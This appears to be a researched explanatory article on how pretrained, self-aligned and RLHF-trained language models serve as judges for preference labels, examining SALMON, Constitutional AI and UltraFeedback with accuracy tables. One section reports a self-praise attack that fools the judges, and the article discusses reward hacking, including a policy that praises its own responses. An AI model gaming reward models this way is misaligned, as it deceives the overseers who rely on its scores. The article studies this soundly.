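# How reliably weak and strong AI judges pick the more helpful response when labelling preference data

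## How a model's choice between two responses becomes training data

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of chat assistants collect tens of thousands of these labels, train a second model on them to score responses, and then train the assistant to write responses that score well. The labels originally came from people, but developers now also get them from language models, mostly because people are slow and expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, estimated that a label on a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person, at 2023 prices. The model that chooses between the responses is called the judge, and a record of its choice is called a synthetic preference.

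Synthetic preferences are only as good as the judge's choices, and judges differ in how their developers trained them.

### What each training stage teaches about comparing

A model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This objective doesn't mark one reply as better than another, but the text contains many reviews, corrections and arguments from which a model can pick up some sense of quality. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this sense in *Constitutional AI* by having pretrained models judge which of two responses was less harmful, with a few worked examples in the prompt to show the format.

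In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good responses to prompts, token by token. The model never sees a worse response beside the good one, so it doesn't have to learn to tell them apart. SFT does teach the model to follow instructions, so it can act as a judge when asked which of two responses is better. But unless the SFT examples included comparison tasks, its skill at comparing comes from pretraining.

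Self-alignment is SFT on responses that the model wrote itself. It removes nearly all the human writing, but the model still learns by imitation, without any comparison between responses. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave written principles and six worked examples to LLaMA-2-70b, a pretrained model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They had it answer a large set of prompts and fine-tuned it on the answers. The fine-tuned model then judged pairs of its own responses.

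In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the response they prefer from each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant, called the policy during training, towards responses that the reward model scores highly. When a model makes some or all of the choices, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

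In RLHF, the reward model trains on pairs of responses, while the policy writes one response at a time and receives a single score for each. The policy's training signal therefore depends on human comparisons, but the standard procedure gives it no practice at reading two responses and picking the better one. RLHF might well make it a better judge anyway, since it had to learn which features of a response people reward, but that is a guess that learning to write better responses also improves judging, and it needs evidence.

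### From two responses to one label

The labelling procedure is much the same across these studies:

1. Sample two responses to one prompt, usually from the model that is about to be trained.
2. Place the prompt and both responses in a template that names them (A) and (B), or 1 and 2, together with an instruction about what to judge.
3. Run the judge up to the point where its next token should name the winner, and read the probability it gives to each name.
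4. Reverse the order of the responses and read the probabilities again.
5. Average the two readings and store the result.

For helpfulness, Lee and colleagues tell the judge that it is an expert rater and should choose the most helpful and honest response. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues instead randomly draw one of 16 principles about harm for each pair of responses, because they found that mixing principles made the reward model more robust.

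Reading probabilities gives more information than reading a one-word verdict, since a judge that barely leans towards A would write the same "A" as one that is certain. The judge may also put some probability on other tokens, so the two values need rescaling to add up to 1. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities of the two names, the rescaled probability of response 1 is

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}} = \sigma(\ell_1-\ell_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

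The difference ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ is the log-odds for response 1. Zero means indifference, and a positive value favours response 1.

The reversal in the fourth step deals with position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Suppose the log-odds for response 1 are +0.8 (a probability of 0.69) when it comes first and −0.2 (0.45) when it comes second. The judge picked whichever response came first in both orders, so a developer who ran only one order would have stored a winner that depended on the order. Averaging the log-odds gives +0.3, or a probability of about 0.574 for response 1.

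We can treat each reading as a content preference c plus or minus a position effect b. Then c + b = 0.8 and c − b = −0.2, so c = 0.3 and b = 0.5. Position therefore affects the judge more than content does in this example, which is invented but not unusual. Averaging the log-odds cancels b exactly if position adds the same amount in both orders, which may not be true of real judges. Sun and colleagues average differences in log-probability in this way. Lee and colleagues average the probabilities themselves, which gives 0.570 in the example. The two methods rarely give very different results unless one of the readings is extreme.

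The developer can now store a hard label ("response 1 wins") or a soft label (0.57 to 0.43). The hard label doesn't record that this pair was nearly a tie. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels in their harmlessness experiments. They suspected this was because the judge was well calibrated, meaning that it was right about 70% of the time on pairs it marked at 0.7. Calibration varies by judge and task, and a badly calibrated judge may be right much more or less often than its soft labels imply.

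A judge can write out an explanation before it chooses, and Lee and colleagues used this variant for the helpfulness labels in their main experiment. But the explanation usually names a winner, after which the probability of that winner is close to 1 and the soft label is almost the same as a hard one. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than a range of 20% to 80% or no limit.

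### From labels to a reward

The reward model is usually a language model with its output replaced by a single number. Developers train it with the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{+})-r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{-})$$

The loss is an average over N labelled pairs. For pair i, xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ⁺ is the response labelled the winner, yᵢ⁻ is the loser, and Δᵢ is the gap between their scores. The reward model r, with adjustable parameters φ, turns a prompt and a response into a score. As above, σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that the first response wins.

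Training lowers the loss by raising the labelled winner's score relative to the loser's. When the scores are equal, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the winner leads by 1, its predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the loser leads by 1, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The formula has no term for whether the label is correct, so a wrong label pushes the scores just as hard in the wrong direction.

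Lee and colleagues adapt the loss to soft labels. If p is the label's probability for response 1 and Δ is the score of response 1 minus that of response 2, the loss on the pair becomes

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = p. In the worked example, the target gap is therefore 0.3, the averaged log-odds. With a hard label on the same pair, the loss keeps falling however much the gap widens.

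Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model in place of the judge. The policy writes a response y to a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and training raises the following objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[(1-\beta)\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)\Big]$$

π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, and 𝔼 is the average over the responses it writes. D_KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the SFT model it started from, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly that drift is penalized (Lee and colleagues used 0.05). Without this penalty, the policy can start producing odd text that reads badly but still scores well. In this version of RLAIF, the judge is never shown the responses the policy writes during reinforcement learning, so its preferences affect the policy only through the reward model.

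### What counts as helpful

Much of the evidence on helpfulness judges relies on one set of human labels, the Anthropic helpful and harmless dataset, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task they chose the more helpful and honest reply, while in a separate task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The base portion, which both Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use, holds about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice, and the researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences, so some of the closest comparisons are missing.

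The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. The longer instructions describe it as a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help directly, or to draw out the information needed to help later, as a friend or an expert would. Padding, needless questions and invented facts count against a reply. One example is a request for the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply that quotes $317 is terrible, because the assistant had no access to prices. A reply that admits this is good, and one that also offers a rough estimate based on the distance is better.

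Judging helpfulness requires knowledge of what is true, which judging harmlessness often doesn't. With the harmlessness prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge sees a single response and answers yes or no to whether it is harmful, for example because it is offensive, discriminatory, or of use in a dangerous or illegal act. A judge can often tell from the wording. Honesty, which the crowdworkers' instructions treat as part of being helpful, is harder to judge that way. In one honesty item from a separate test written by Anthropic researchers, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. The other reply is a fluent account whose style doesn't reveal its errors. It gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number a candidate needs as at least 250, but the correct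 figures are 538 and 270. The test's writers marked the first reply as better because it is honest, even though it is unhelpful, but the reward models of Bai and colleagues strongly preferred the second.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Medical advice can be harmful because it is wrong, and a reply that ignores the question is unhelpful to any reader.

The human labellers also faced the same difficulty. Their instructions told them to fact-check, but Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and report that workers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. Some of the human labels therefore record what only looked helpful. A judge that caught a false detail would disagree with those labels and be marked wrong.

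This matters for the main yardstick, judge accuracy: the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that human annotators preferred. Lee and colleagues, who call it AI labeler alignment, write it as

$$z_{acc}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j P^{AI}_{i,j}=p^{H}_i\Big]$$

D is the number of pairs. For pair i, the arg max picks the response the judge gave the higher probability, p^H is the human choice, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score 50%. A soft label of 0.57 counts the same as one of 0.99, so the measure doesn't assess the judge's calibration.

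An accuracy of 100% is not a sensible target either. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs from the Anthropic data. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unusually poor, but taken at face value, the result means that a typical Anthropic researcher acting as the judge would have had an accuracy of about 63%. A judge that scores in the high sixties on helpfulness could therefore be mediocre or close to the highest accuracy that labels like these allow.

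### The claim under test

The claim is that a judge trained only with SFT or self-alignment often can't tell which of two responses is more helpful, so its labels are worse and a stronger, RLHF-trained model should do the labelling. Sun and colleagues argue that written helpfulness principles remove the need to start from an RLHF-trained model, but they also suspect that their finished assistant invents facts and makes reasoning errors because of the limits of reward models that began as SFT models.

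Evidence that a judge is less accurate doesn't establish that its labels will produce a worse reward model. A reward model averages over thousands of labels, so scattered mistakes may partly cancel out, while consistent ones would not.

The phrase "stronger RLHF-trained model" also combines size, general ability and preference training. Larger models tend to know more, but two models of equal size can differ considerably in ability, and either can be with or without RLHF. Published comparisons often change more than one of these factors. When Bai and colleagues had the *Constitutional AI* judge reason in writing, they also replaced the pretrained judge with an RLHF-trained one, because the latter wrote better reasoning. Lee and colleagues compared judges of three sizes from Google's PaLM 2 model family, all with instruction tuning and none with reinforcement learning, so preference training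 can't explain the differences between them. Isolating the effect of RLHF would require testing one model before and after RLHF on the same pairs with the same prompt.

If a judge's accuracy comes from its size or general ability, a developer can use a bigger SFT model as the judge. If it comes from preference training, someone must already have collected human comparisons, so the synthetic labels still depend on human data.

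## A self-aligned model as its own judge: the SALMON experiment

Sun and colleagues point out that earlier RLAIF work mostly made assistants safer after RLHF had already made them helpful, so it still depended on human comparisons. They asked whether AI feedback could completely replace human feedback, for helpfulness and general ability as well as safety, starting from a model that had only been pretrained. They concluded that it could. They named the method SALMON and the resulting assistant Dromedary-2.

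The complaint about weak judges comes from an appendix to the same paper, where the researchers write that their SFT-based or self-aligned judge "occasionally struggles to discern the more helpful response" because it hasn't had the RLHF training that judges in earlier work had, and that this lowers the quality of the labels. They give no count or example, so the size of the problem has to be estimated from their procedure and test results.

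### How Self-Align produced the judge

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) had introduced Self-Align earlier the same year, using the pretrained model LLaMA-65b, 16 written principles and five worked examples. The principles are short rules with names such as "candor" (admit what you don't know) and "numerical sensitivity". Each worked example has a user's question, a line of "internal thoughts" and a reply. In one, the user asks who is president of the US in 2025. The internal thoughts include the fact that the model's knowledge ends in 2021 and list the relevant rules, which are those on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. The model then replies that it can't know, and names the president at the time its knowledge ended.

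The pretrained model's prompt contains the principles, the examples and a new question. The model writes thoughts and then a reply, as in the examples. The researchers then fine-tune the pretrained model on only the questions and replies, a step they call principle engraving. The fine-tuned model answers in the same manner without the long prompt, whose fixed part took up more than 1,700 tokens.

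The first self-aligned model often gave very short answers. The researchers fixed this with an extra stage called verbose cloning, which trained the model on longer answers it had written when prompted for detail. For SALMON, they added two things to the prompt: a principle about replying in the user's language, and a sixth worked example whose reply gives an overview, then specifics, then a summary. With this prompt, LLaMA-2-70b did well enough that they could drop verbose cloning. They fine-tuned it on its own answers to about 150,000 prompts, 90,000 of them from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They kept only the user's first message from each conversation, so ChatGPT's replies did not enter the training data.

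### Why principles might replace an RLHF-trained starting model

The AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* covered only harmlessness, whereas Sun and colleagues also wrote principles about helpfulness and honesty. They argue that these principles let a policy learn to be helpful during reinforcement learning, without needing RLHF beforehand.

This explains where the policy's helpfulness could come from, but it assumes that the judge can apply the principles. A principle favouring responses "directly pertinent to the query" gives the judge a criterion, but the judge must still work out which of two responses is more pertinent. A principle about accuracy can't supply the facts the judge needs, however it is worded. Because the self-aligned model judges its own responses, the same mistaken information may well lead it to write a false statement and then fail to mark it down.

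### One score for each principle

Sun and colleagues took 9,800 opening prompts from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, and sampled two responses to each from the self-aligned model. The same model then compared the responses. In ALMoST and RLCD, two other methods from the same year, the developers instead assume in advance which response is better, based on how they generated each one.

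The judge compares each pair of responses under one of ten principles at a time. The principles include "Concise", "Honest and Accurate", "Ethical", "Specific" and "Comprehensive", but none is simply "helpful". For principle k, the score sₖ is the log-odds for response A, averaged over both orders of the responses as before.

To build a training record, the researchers draw a random subset S of the principles and randomly negate some of them. The negated version of "Concise", for example, asks for a response that avoids answering directly. Let nₖ be −1 for a negated principle and +1 otherwise. The principle with the largest score difference sets the label:

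$$k^*=\arg\max_{k\in S}|s_k|,\qquad \text{A wins if } n_{k^*}s_{k^*}>0,\ \text{otherwise B wins}$$

Suppose that a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A gives four short steps. Response B gives the same steps, explains why hot water shrinks wool and adds two alternatives. The researchers draw three principles, and the judge produces these readings, all of which are invented:

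| Principle | Log-odds for A, A shown first | Log-odds for A, B shown first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | +1.5 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Honest and Accurate | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Comprehensive | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.8 |

If the draw negates nothing, "Concise" has the largest difference and A wins. If the draw negates "Concise", its score becomes −1.1, which is still the largest in magnitude, and B wins. If the draw leaves "Concise" out, "Comprehensive" determines the winner, which is also B. The same two responses can therefore appear in the data with different winners. These records are consistent because each one includes the principles in force, which the reward model receives as input.

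Accuracy didn't influence the label in any of these cases. When a judge can't tell which response is more accurate, its score for "Honest and Accurate" will be near zero, and a principle on which it has a firmer preference will decide the label. This is sensible if the judge's firm preferences are usually right, but it could also mean that few labels carry information about factual accuracy. Sun and colleagues don't report how often each principle decided a label.

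If every score contains some random error, picking the largest difference also tends to favour differences that the error inflated. Averaging across the principles would reduce this effect, but the label would no longer reflect any particular principle, and the researchers wanted the reward model to learn to follow particular principles.

### A reward model that reads principles

The SALMON reward model takes the list of principles P as input along with the prompt x and the response y, so its score is r(x, y, P). The list is presented as an annotation guideline, which says that a good response should meet all of the criteria. The model is still trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the same P to score both responses in a pair. After training, a developer can change what the model rewards by editing the guideline.

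Sun and colleagues wanted this flexibility mainly to deal with reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce text that scores well without being better. The usual remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons of the policy's latest responses, as Meta did every week while training LLaMA-2-Chat. Sun and colleagues instead read the policy's outputs, described each bad pattern in a sentence and added a principle against it. For example, the policy ended responses by praising them, so they added a principle that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response. They credit the negated principles with teaching the reward model to understand prohibitions like this one. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses the limits of a fixed reward model differently, with a model that keeps updating its own judgements during alignment.

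Before training the reward model on synthetic labels, Sun and colleagues trained it on 160,000 human comparisons from the Anthropic helpful and harmless dataset and 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford SHP dataset, to help it generalize and make it harder to hack. Yet their table of human supervision lists zero preference annotations for Dromedary-2, against 1,418,091 for LLaMA-2-Chat.

The figure of zero human comparisons is defensible in a narrow sense, since the researchers collected none themselves and nobody compared Dromedary-2's own responses. But the reward model learned from many human choices about helpfulness and harm, so the experiment can't show that AI feedback replaces human comparisons. The full paper's abstract describes the method as "eliminating" the reliance on newly collected human preferences, while Sun and colleagues' abstract on the ICLR conference site uses "reducing",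 which fits the procedure better.

### How often the judge agreed with people

Sun and colleagues tested the judge directly on Anthropic's pairs. They gave the self-aligned model no worked examples and asked it which of two answers was more helpful. In a separate run they asked which was more harmless. They also tested several reward models, and made a third version of the test by adding a self-praising sentence to the helpfulness pairs. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

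| Model making the choice | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-aligned judge, asked for the more helpful answer | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Self-aligned judge, asked for the more harmless answer | 67.2 | 54.3 | 19.1 |
| SALMON reward model before the synthetic labels | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| SALMON reward model, helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
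| SALMON reward model, harmlessness principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| SALMON reward model, principles against self-praise | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| LLaMA-2 helpfulness reward model | 72.0 | 71.0 | – |
| LLaMA-2 safety reward model | 55.4 | 74.7 | – |
| Open Assistant reward model | 67.7 | 68.4 | – |
| SteamSHP-XL reward model | 66.8 | 34.2 | – |

On helpfulness, the judge disagreed with people on 31.6% of pairs, only about 37 more per 1,000 than the best model in the table, which disagreed on 27.9%. It also slightly beat the Open Assistant and SteamSHP-XL reward models, which are much smaller but were trained on preferences. The SALMON reward model had learned from the choices of Anthropic's own crowdworkers, whose labels make up the test, but the judge had not. By the standard of these labels, the judge seems usually able to tell which response is more helpful.

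The 0.3-point gain from the synthetic labels (71.8% to 72.1%) is too small to mean much. If the test had 2,000 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy would be about one percentage point. The judge's 3.6-point deficit against LLaMA-2's helpfulness reward model is probably not due to chance.

That deficit doesn't measure the advantage of an RLHF-trained judge. LLaMA-2's reward models learned to score responses from human comparisons, and Meta then used them to train LLaMA-2-Chat. Sun and colleagues didn't ask LLaMA-2-Chat, or any other RLHF-trained assistant, to choose between the same answers. LLaMA-2-Chat-70b would have been a good comparison, because it is the same size as their judge and was trained from the same pretrained model. In their remark about weak judges, they therefore compare their judge with one whose accuracy they didn't measure on these pairs.

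HHH Eval, a small set of answer pairs that tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, comes closest to that comparison. On its helpfulness pairs, the pretrained LLaMA-2-70b chose correctly 90% of the time, LLaMA-2-Chat 92% and ChatGPT 85%. With only 59 such pairs, LLaMA-2-Chat's lead over its pretrained model amounts to one pair. In Sun and colleagues' earlier Self-Align experiments, LLaMA-65b scored 83% before self-alignment and 86% after. Neither self-alignment nor RLHF seems to have changed accuracy much. But most of these models scored 85% or more, so the pairs are probably too easy to reveal differences that would matter on Anthropic's crowdworker data.

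In those earlier experiments, verbose cloning improved the model's written answers, but the model's overall accuracy on HHH Eval fell from 85% to 83%, and it got worse at ranking true answers in a separate multiple-choice test. The researchers called this a "verbose tax". The drop on HHH Eval amounts to only a few pairs, but it gives some reason not to assume that a model becomes a better judge as it learns to write better responses.

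Dromedary-2's judge did much worse on harmlessness, although one might expect that criterion to be easier. The relevant figure is 54.3%, barely above chance and far below the 70.3% the reward model reached before training on any synthetic labels. The 44.2% isn't a fair measure, because it comes from asking for the more helpful answer on pairs where people had chosen the less harmful one. When a user asks for something dangerous, the answer that does more of what the user wants is often the more harmful one.

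The judge's answers also depended little on which criterion it was given. On the helpfulness pairs, its accuracy was 68.4% when the researchers asked for the more helpful answer and 67.2% when they asked for the more harmless one. The SALMON reward model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 72.1% to 59.2% when the researchers swapped helpfulness principles for harmlessness principles. One explanation is that the judge mostly chose answers on general quality, whatever the criterion. That would be a problem for the labelling procedure, because ten principles are only useful if the judge scores them differently. The labelling prompt spells out each principle in a full sentence, which may have helped the judge distinguish them.

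### The self-praise attack

The sentence in the third test describes the response as engaging perfectly with the instruction and as helpful, natural, accurate, safe and very detailed. Sun and colleagues don't state which response in each pair received it, but it was almost certainly the one that people rejected, because the judge scored only 20.0%. If both responses had carried the sentence, accuracy would have stayed near 68%. A judge that always chose the response with the sentence would have scored about 50% if the researchers had placed it at random, and 100% if they had always placed it on the preferred response.

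One sentence therefore made the judge pick the worse response in four pairs out of five. If it never corrected a wrong choice, it reversed about 71% of the judge's correct ones. This error is consistent, so it doesn't average out over thousands of labels.

The reward model became much more vulnerable to the same attack after training on the synthetic labels. Before that stage, the sentence reduced its accuracy from 71.8% to 56.3%. Afterwards, with helpfulness principles in its guideline, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 17.3%. Testing only on ordinary pairs would have missed this change, because accuracy on them was about the same before and after training.

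The reward model may have picked up the weakness from the judge, since 17.3% is close to the judge's 20.0%. But the input format changed at the same stage. The new reward model is given a guideline full of words such as "accurate" and "natural", and the planted sentence repeats several of them. The model might have scored the response highly because the sentence matched the guideline, whoever had labelled the data. Separating the two explanations would require training the same kind of reward model on labels from people, or from a judge that resists the attack, and then repeating the test.

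When the attack added self-praise to the worse response in each pair, a principle against self-comment raised the reward model's accuracy to 89.8%. This shows that the model can follow a new prohibition, but the figure overstates how well it judges helpfulness. The model scored 69.8% on ordinary pairs and would have stayed near that figure if it had ignored the added sentence. It did better because only the worse response contained self-praise, so penalizing self-praise identified the better one. The same principle would count against a good response that happened to comment on itself. Someone also has to notice the attack before they can write a principle against it.

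### What reinforcement learning did for Dromedary-2

Sun and colleagues evaluated the finished assistant mainly on two benchmarks graded by GPT-4, and left human evaluation to later work. MT-Bench has two-turn conversations, which GPT-4 marks out of 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and its score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Assistant | MT-Bench | First turn | Second turn | AlpacaEval |
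|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 6.91 | 7.48 | 6.34 | – |
| Dromedary-2 after reinforcement learning | 7.37 | 7.77 | 6.96 | 88.32% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-70b | 6.88 | 7.04 | 6.73 | 92.66% |
| ChatGPT | 7.94 | 8.08 | 7.81 | 89.37% |

Before reinforcement learning, the self-aligned model already matched LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench. Reinforcement learning then raised its score by 0.46 points, with the larger gain on the second turn. On AlpacaEval, LLaMA-2-Chat still scored more than four percentage points higher. These results leave it unclear which assistant is better, but they show that a policy can improve considerably when its reward model is trained partly on a self-aligned judge's labels.

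How much of the improvement came from those labels is harder to say. The reward model also contained what it had learned from human comparisons, and the researchers added two hand-written rewards because they didn't fully trust their judge. One was a bonus for answering in the language of the prompt. The other was a bonus for length, on the grounds that users and RLHF-trained assistants tend to prefer longer responses:

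$$\text{length bonus}=c\cdot\frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{1024}$$

SALMON set c, the weight on response length, to 5 for general questions and to −2 for reasoning questions, where longer responses lost points. On a general question, 300 extra tokens earned about 1.46 points. If the reward model's scores entered the total unscaled, this bonus equals a score gap that gives the higher-scoring response an 81% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model.

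The length bonus makes the benchmark results hard to interpret, because GPT-4 is also an RLHF-trained assistant and may prefer the longer responses that the bonus rewards. In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, an explanation of quantum superposition grows from two paragraphs to an introduction, four numbered points and a summary. Length doesn't explain some other changes. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave 8 as the remainder of a division by 4, and afterwards it gave the correct answer, 0. It also declined to speak as Elon Musk before the training but did so afterwards. Its score for truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around false claims, rose from 0.89 to 0.98.

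Sun and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would repeat the reinforcement learning with the same bonuses but use the reward model as it was before training on the synthetic labels. They did apply SALMON to LLaMA-2-Chat, using principles that left out safety, and its MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.95. The synthetic labels may help less when a policy already has extensive human preference training, although this run used different principles and lasted only 100 steps.

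The researchers suspect that Dromedary-2's invented facts and reasoning errors come from its SFT-initialized reward model, and they propose adding fact-checking tools to reduce them. They separately list the pretrained model's limited knowledge as a weakness, which could produce the same errors. The right remedy depends on the cause. If the judge lacks preference training, LLaMA-2-Chat-70b should catch more false statements than the self-aligned model does. If it lacks knowledge, LLaMA-2-Chat would miss many of the same ones, because it learned most of its facts in the same pretraining. The honesty pairs of HHH Eval offer a little evidence. LLaMA-2-Chat chose correctly on 75% of them and the pretrained LLaMA-2-70b on 77%, a difference of one pair out of 61, so there is no sign that RLHF made the model better at recognizing honest answers.

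## Labels from an RLHF-trained model: what they add and what they carry over

Sun and colleagues blamed their judge's lapses on its lack of RLHF training and said that judges in earlier work had received such training. *Constitutional AI*, the best-known of those earlier projects, only partly fits that description, because in the basic version of its method a pretrained model judged the pairs and the RLHF-trained model did other jobs.

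### Where RLHF entered Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that they had trained by RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these, and a pretrained model had generated the rest. The assistant answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times under written principles. It also answered 135,296 ordinary prompts, twice each. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten and ordinary answers. This model became the starting policy and also wrote the pairs of responses that the judge compared. It was fairly helpful before the judge labelled anything, because it had imitated an assistant trained on human comparisons.

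The researchers used the RLHF-trained assistant as the judge only in the variant with written reasoning, and they limited its otherwise near-certain probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the finished assistants gave more extreme responses. Under the soft-label loss, a label of 0.6 sets a target score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, compared with about 4.6 for a label of 0.99. Because the limit puts almost every label at 40% or 60%, the reward model learns which response the judge preferred but very little about how strongly. This doesn't show that RLHF makes a judge overconfident, because the researchers introduced the RLHF-trained judge and the written reasoning together.

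In comparisons by crowdworkers, the assistant trained with the reasoning judge seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained with the pretrained judge. Both runs used the same human labels for helpfulness, so the small loss in helpfulness can't come from a judge picking the less helpful response.

Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could judge responses, using 438 pairs. Models already scored well over 90% on the 221 original HHH Eval pairs, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms, including some in which an evasive reply was the wrong choice. They compared reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that answered each pair as a multiple-choice question. Step-by-step reasoning made the larger language models much more accurate, and averaging over five samples of reasoning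 helped a little more. Based on the trend across model sizes, the researchers expected language models larger than 52 billion parameters to match the human-trained reward models.

The test combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and about half of it is the new pairs focused on harm, so a judge could do well on it and still be mediocre at choosing the more helpful response.

Bai and colleagues also found that the RLHF-trained assistant's written critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the second rewrite, the reply describes stealing as "unethical and illegal", but the next critique is that the assistant should have mentioned that theft is illegal.

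### Why the helpfulness labels stayed human

The reward model in *Constitutional AI* learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by the judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. The researchers' stated reason for this split was to show that a purely helpful assistant could become harmless without human labels for harm, not that models can't judge helpfulness. They note that they could have mixed human and model labels for both qualities.

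*Constitutional AI* also expected that developers could achieve helpfulness without human feedback, starting from a pretrained model and extensive prompting, but left this for later work. SALMON attempted roughly that. *Constitutional AI* contains no evidence about how a policy turns out when it is trained on a model's helpfulness labels, so it can't support the claim that such labels need an RLHF-trained judge.

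### Buying labels from a stronger model

Most open-source developers couldn't afford large sets of human comparisons, but they could pay for access to a commercial chat model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool included strong and weak models from the same series, so that a given writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. Otherwise the reward model might have learned to recognize style instead of quality.

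GPT-4 then gave each response a score from 1 to 5 on each of four aspects: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means admitting uncertainty where it exists. Cui and colleagues took several steps to make the scores more consistent:

1. They split overall quality into the four aspects, so that GPT-4 didn't have to weigh everything at once.
2. They wrote a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means.
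3. They put all four responses into one request, so that GPT-4 scored them against each other.
4. They required a written rationale with the scores.

Averaging the scores for the four aspects gives each response a single number, and comparing these numbers gives a preference. Truthfulness therefore counts in every label, whereas in SALMON a single principle decided each label. But including truthfulness only helps if GPT-4 scores it correctly.

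To see whether the labels matched human preferences, Cui and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-2-13B and tested them on four datasets of human choices. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Labels used to train the reward model | Anthropic helpfulness | OpenAI WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | Stanford SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels only | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4's labels plus three human datasets | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
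| Meta's LLaMA-2 helpfulness model (70B) | 72.0 | – | 75.5 | 80.0 |

The three human datasets were Anthropic's, the summaries and SHP. Adding them raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.2 points on tests drawn from the same datasets, but by only 0.1 points on WebGPT, which contributed no training data. Much of the apparent benefit of human labels may therefore come from the model learning the habits of particular groups of annotators. On WebGPT, the model trained only on GPT-4's labels scored 2.5 points higher than the best other open reward model that Cui and colleagues tested.

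Sun and colleagues' self-aligned judge scored 68.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, slightly above the 66.7% here. This doesn't show that it is a better judge than GPT-4, because the 66.7% belongs to a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on GPT-4's labels for different prompts. The self-aligned judge had 70 billion parameters and compared the test responses itself.

### Whether the choice of strong judge matters

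In *Tulu 3* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI adapted this pipeline for a family of open models. Their judge, GPT-4o, scored four responses to each prompt on the same four aspects. They kept the response with the highest average score as the winner and drew the loser at random from those with lower averages. They then trained mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

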